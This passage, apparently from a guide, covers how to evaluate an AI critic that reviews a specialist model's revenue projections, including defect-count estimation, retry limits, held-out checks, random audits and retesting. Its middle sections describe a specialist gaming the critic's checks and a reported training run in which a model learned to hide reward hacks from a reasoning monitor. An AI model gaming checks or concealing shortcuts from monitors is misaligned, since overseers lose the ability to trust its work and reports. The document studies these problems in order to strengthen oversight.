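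The original studies couldn't detect this problem. Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced the method to software inspection in 1992, applying it to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs. Inspectors searched each document on their own before they met. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so Eick and colleagues asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes.

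Briand and colleagues later tested the method on requirements documents with known, naturally occurring defects, which software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center inspected. The estimates were generally too low, and no version of the method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the recommended versions had median errors of 5% to 16%. A team could easily run four critics, but even the panel of nine model judges described earlier was worth only about two independent votes.

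An estimate of the total number of defects can be too low and still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a team that repeats an inspection unless it has found at least 57% of the defects. If the team has found 20 of 30 defects and the formula estimates a total of 24, the team will think it has found 83% rather than 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so it is right to stop. But if it has found only 15, the same estimate would put the share at 63% when it is actually 50%, and the team would stop too early. So a high estimate of unfound errors is a reason to review again, but a low one doesn't prove that the work is clean.

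The estimate improves if the two lists come from different kinds of source. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from their logs. With two activity logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what had changed by the end of each run raised this to 269. For revenue projections, the equivalent would be to compare a critic's list with errors that an analyst found in the original accounts or that later results exposed. Theodoro also found that the estimates could fail without warning. When simulated losses fell 20% more heavily on actions that the end record couldn't show, the share of intervals containing the true number dropped from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened.

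*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates how often new failure modes will appear by dividing the number of modes seen exactly once by the number of cases examined. If a team has read 200 randomly chosen projections and seen six failure modes once each, about 3% of future projections will show a mode it has never seen. This estimate is slightly too high on average, which makes it safer than capture-recapture, but it leaves out failures that the readers don't recognise.

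### When the specialist works towards approval

Testing measures a critic on work that the specialist produced without regard to the critic. In use, a system may let the specialist retry until the critic approves. This selects for work that passes, and some of it passes only because the critic made a mistake.

In this invented example, the specialist gets the same 80 of 100 projections right and the same 20 wrong, however often it tries. The critic judges each attempt independently, approving 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones.

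| Attempts allowed | Sound projections approved | Wrong projections approved | Errors among approved projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 80 | 13 | 14.1% |
| 5 | 80 | 17 | 17.2% |
| 10 | 80 | 19 | 19.5% |

After ten attempts, the critic has almost no effect, because by then it has approved nearly every wrong projection at least once. Retrying works much better when the specialist sometimes gets a hard projection right, as in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, where retrying raised accuracy. It is most dangerous for projections the specialist always gets wrong. A low limit on attempts helps, and the system should record how many attempts each projection took so the team can check whether late approvals are less reliable.

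Tuning the specialist on the critic's verdicts has a similar but lasting effect. Suppose the specialist makes 100 errors in 1,000 projections and the critic catches 70. The team improves the specialist's instructions until 60 of those 70 no longer occur. The specialist now makes only 40 errors, but the critic catches just 10 of them. Its catch rate has fallen from 70% to 25%, even though the critic hasn't changed.

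The specialist may also learn to pass the critic's checks without improving. The growth check described earlier allows a high growth rate if a cited document explains why faster growth should last. A specialist tuned against that check might start citing a document in every projection, whether or not the document supports the figure. The critic would then approve more projections, even though the growth rates stayed as high as before.

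There is some evidence that models respond to how they expect a grader to behave. According to *Why do models task game*, DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to take shortcuts depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether it will get points for partial success. An earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, nevertheless found that adding a monitor to the training reward could produce more capable and better-behaved agents if the optimisation was light.

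### Google's training run

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a measured example of a model that learned to hide the behavior a penalty was meant to stop. The penalty was for shortcuts, also called reward hacks, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. In one small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

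Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, because the model took more shortcuts and mentioned a smaller share of them. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's discussion of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly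 and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Reviewing finished work differs from this training penalty in two ways. First, a model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, but an unsupported growth rate is an error in the projection itself, so a critic can check it against the accounts regardless of what the specialist wrote while working. Second, the penalty changed the model, while an objection in ordinary use affects only the projection under review.

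The cases become more alike if the team tunes the specialist on the critic's verdicts and the projections include notes on how the specialist chose its figures. If the critic rejects every projection with the note "acquisitions not checked", the specialist may learn to leave out the note. The critic should treat such a note as a request to check for acquisitions, and the team shouldn't count it against the specialist.

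### Held-out checks and random audits

The team needs to hold some checks out of the specialist's work to tell whether the specialist is improving or only getting better at passing the critic's review. For example, it could leave the comparison with similar companies out of the critic's instructions and run it separately once a month. If approvals rise while results on the held-out check stay the same, the specialist is probably learning to satisfy the critic. Once the team uses a held-out check to tune the specialist, it has to replace that check with a new one.

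People should also audit a random sample of the work that the critic passed. In the opening example, the critic flagged 250 of 1,000 projections, 70 of them correctly, and passed 750. If an analyst checks 100 of those 750 and finds 4 errors, this suggests that about 30 of the 750 are wrong and that the critic catches about 70% of errors. With a sample of this size, the critic could have missed from about 12 to 74 errors, so its catch rate could be between 49% and 86%. Combining the monthly audits narrows the range, provided neither model has changed.

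Projections can have different chances of being sampled, as long as the team knows those chances. For example, the team might check all 50 passed projections with fast growth and find 6 errors, then check a random 70 of the other 700 and find 2. Because the team checked one in ten of the second group, each error found there counts as ten, so the estimate is 6 + 20 = 26 errors.

Having the critic label more work does not replace an audit. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled job adverts for a statistical analysis. With 10,000 adverts, the 95% interval contained the true result less than 10% of the time, because the larger sample narrowed the interval without correcting the model's bias.

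Nor can the team safely work out the error rate from the critic's flags:

share wrong = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / Youden's J

With 25% of projections flagged, a false alarm rate of 20% and a J of 0.5, the formula gives the correct answer of 10%. But if the false alarm rate were really 22%, the answer would be about 6%. A weak critic magnifies such mistakes, because the formula divides by J. In simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), when the judge had a J of 0.2, the formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best methods that combine a judge's verdicts with a small labelled sample.

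### Retesting after a change

A critic's error rates are specific to the specialist it reviews. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one agent to another, because they can depend on the work the judge reads. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* estimated differences in performance from judges' verdicts alone, and its intervals contained the difference measured by the tests in only 80% of cases. A majority vote of the three judges still led to three release decisions that conflicted with the tests.

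The right test depends on what changed:

| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| The critic's model, instructions or tools | The stored test set, comparing the old and new verdicts on each item |
| The specialist's model, instructions or tools | New projections with fresh labels, because the old errors may no longer occur |
| Neither, as far as the team knows | A few stored items every month, in case a provider has updated a model, along with the usual audit |

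Before switching to a new specialist, the team can run it alongside the old one on the same accounts and have an analyst read a random sample of its work. The sample may reveal failure modes that the critic has no check for. Until the team has labelled enough errors, it should treat the critic's catch rate as unknown and have people review more of the work the critic passes.

If the team calculates an ordinary 95% interval after every monthly audit and reacts whenever the result looks bad, chance alone will eventually produce a false warning. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that allows for repeated checks. A simpler option is to fix the review dates and sample sizes in advance and confirm any bad result on a new sample before changing the critic.

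A retest may also show that a new specialist makes so few errors that the critic's review is no longer worth running. The team could then turn off the review but keep the coded checks and the random audits.
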